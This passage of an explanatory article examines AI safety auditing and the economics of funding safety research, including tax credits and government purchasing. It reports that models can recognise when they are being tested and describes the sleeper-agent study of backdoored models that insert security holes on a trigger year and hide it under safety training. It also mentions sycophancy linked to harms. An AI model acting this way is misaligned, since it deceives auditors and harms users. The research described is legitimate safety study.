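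Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that a model's awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Wang and Soni. Requiring models to pass an audit before they can be sold could make the problem worse. A developer that keeps retraining a model until it passes might teach it to recognise the test rather than to behave well.

The researchers who caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests did so by testing its cars on ordinary roads, and auditors can similarly examine records of how people use a model. This works for common failures but is much less useful for rare ones, because nobody can safely give a model a real opportunity to steal its own weights to see what it does. An auditor can still confirm that a developer guards its weights, monitors its agents and has run the tests it promised, but can't certify that a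 model would behave well in every important situation.

### Does commercial work improve alignment anyway?

Some work that developers do to sell their products has also made models easier to control. Early language models tended to continue the user's text instead of doing what the user asked. In 2022 OpenAI described fixing this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The trained models also made up facts less often. Researchers had developed the technique partly to align AI with human wishes, and it later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

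According to Semafor, Amodei argues that the controllable models businesses want are also necessary to avoid disaster. Anthropic says in its prospectus that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, but admits that the returns on safety investment are unclear.

Training a model to give answers people like can also teach it to flatter them. One of the AI Safety Index's expert graders said that some of the worst harm so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, arguably came from models that went too far in pleasing or obeying their users.

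It is also unclear whether this kind of training removes deception. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described a 2023 plan by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, to test this by building a deliberately deceptive model. His colleague Jared Kaplan warned him not to assume the answer, since ordinary training might eliminate the deception.

In January 2024, Hubinger and his colleagues reported that they had trained some models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training. In related experiments, training a model on prompts that provoked its bad behaviour taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the problem. The study shows that a model can go through ordinary commercial training and still be dangerous, but it doesn't show that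 models become deceptive by themselves, because the researchers deliberately trained these models to deceive.

### Why nobody wants to pay for shared research

In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt and let its competitors copy it. AI developers that publish safety research similarly pay for discoveries that their competitors can use for free.

Suppose a research project costs $200 million and would save each of six developers $60 million in accident costs. The project would save the industry $360 million, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $140 million. It would lose that money even if the law made every developer pay for all the harm its own models do, because no developer earns anything from preventing its competitors' accidents. Regulators can't easily solve this problem, since they can require a known safeguard but can't order a company to discover a new one.

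A developer could keep the discovery secret and advertise a safer model, but the other five would remain as dangerous as before. Sharing can also benefit the developer indirectly. Arbel credits the seat belt with helping to make Volvo one of the world's best-known car brands. However, Ford had sold seat belts as a $9 option in 1956 and gained no competitive edge, and buyers can see a seat belt far more easily than they can judge an AI model's safety.

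### Tax credits and government purchases

Arbel and the tax expert Mirit Eyal propose a tax credit for safety research. Their precedent is a 1983 US law that gave drug companies a tax credit for developing drugs for rare diseases. Hundreds of these drugs later won approval. Arbel argues that rich companies didn't need help with financing, but the credit changed which research was worth doing.

A tax credit avoids part of the measurement problem because it rewards research spending, so no one has to measure how much safer a model has become. But the credit has to be large if competitors get most of the benefit. In the example, the government would have to pay 70 percent of the cost before a developer could break even. The 1983 law also gave drug makers seven years of exclusive sales, but that kind of incentive wouldn't reward a developer for a safety method it gives away.

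Officials would also have to decide which research qualifies. Arbel concedes that safety and capability research are hard to separate, but thinks it would be irrational for companies to devise elaborate schemes to misuse a modest credit. They might not need to, because a developer could truthfully describe work on following instructions as safety research and collect the credit for something it would have done anyway. Giving the credit only for published research would reduce this problem, since developers usually keep their most valuable improvements to themselves.

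Arbel suggests that governments instead reward safer developers by giving them priority for federal contracts, and by giving private customers a tax credit of perhaps 10 percent when they buy certified AI services. If a developer had $20 billion a year in eligible sales, its customers would save $2 billion, many times the wages of a typical safety team. The credit could influence foreign developers too. Arbel says Korean and Japanese manufacturers redesigned products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives.

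An inspector can measure how much electricity a fridge uses, but nobody has an equally reliable test for whether an AI model is deceptive. A large reward for certification would also give developers a strong reason to pass as cheaply as possible. And governments don't always want more safeguards. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting military uses of Claude.

Purchasing conditions seem most useful for things an inspector can check, such as whether a developer guards its weights and gives evaluators proper access. They could also require suppliers to pay for published safety research, but this would raise little money unless the government were a very large customer. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon is worth at most $200 million, and five percent of that is $10 million, a twentieth of what the research project in the example would cost.
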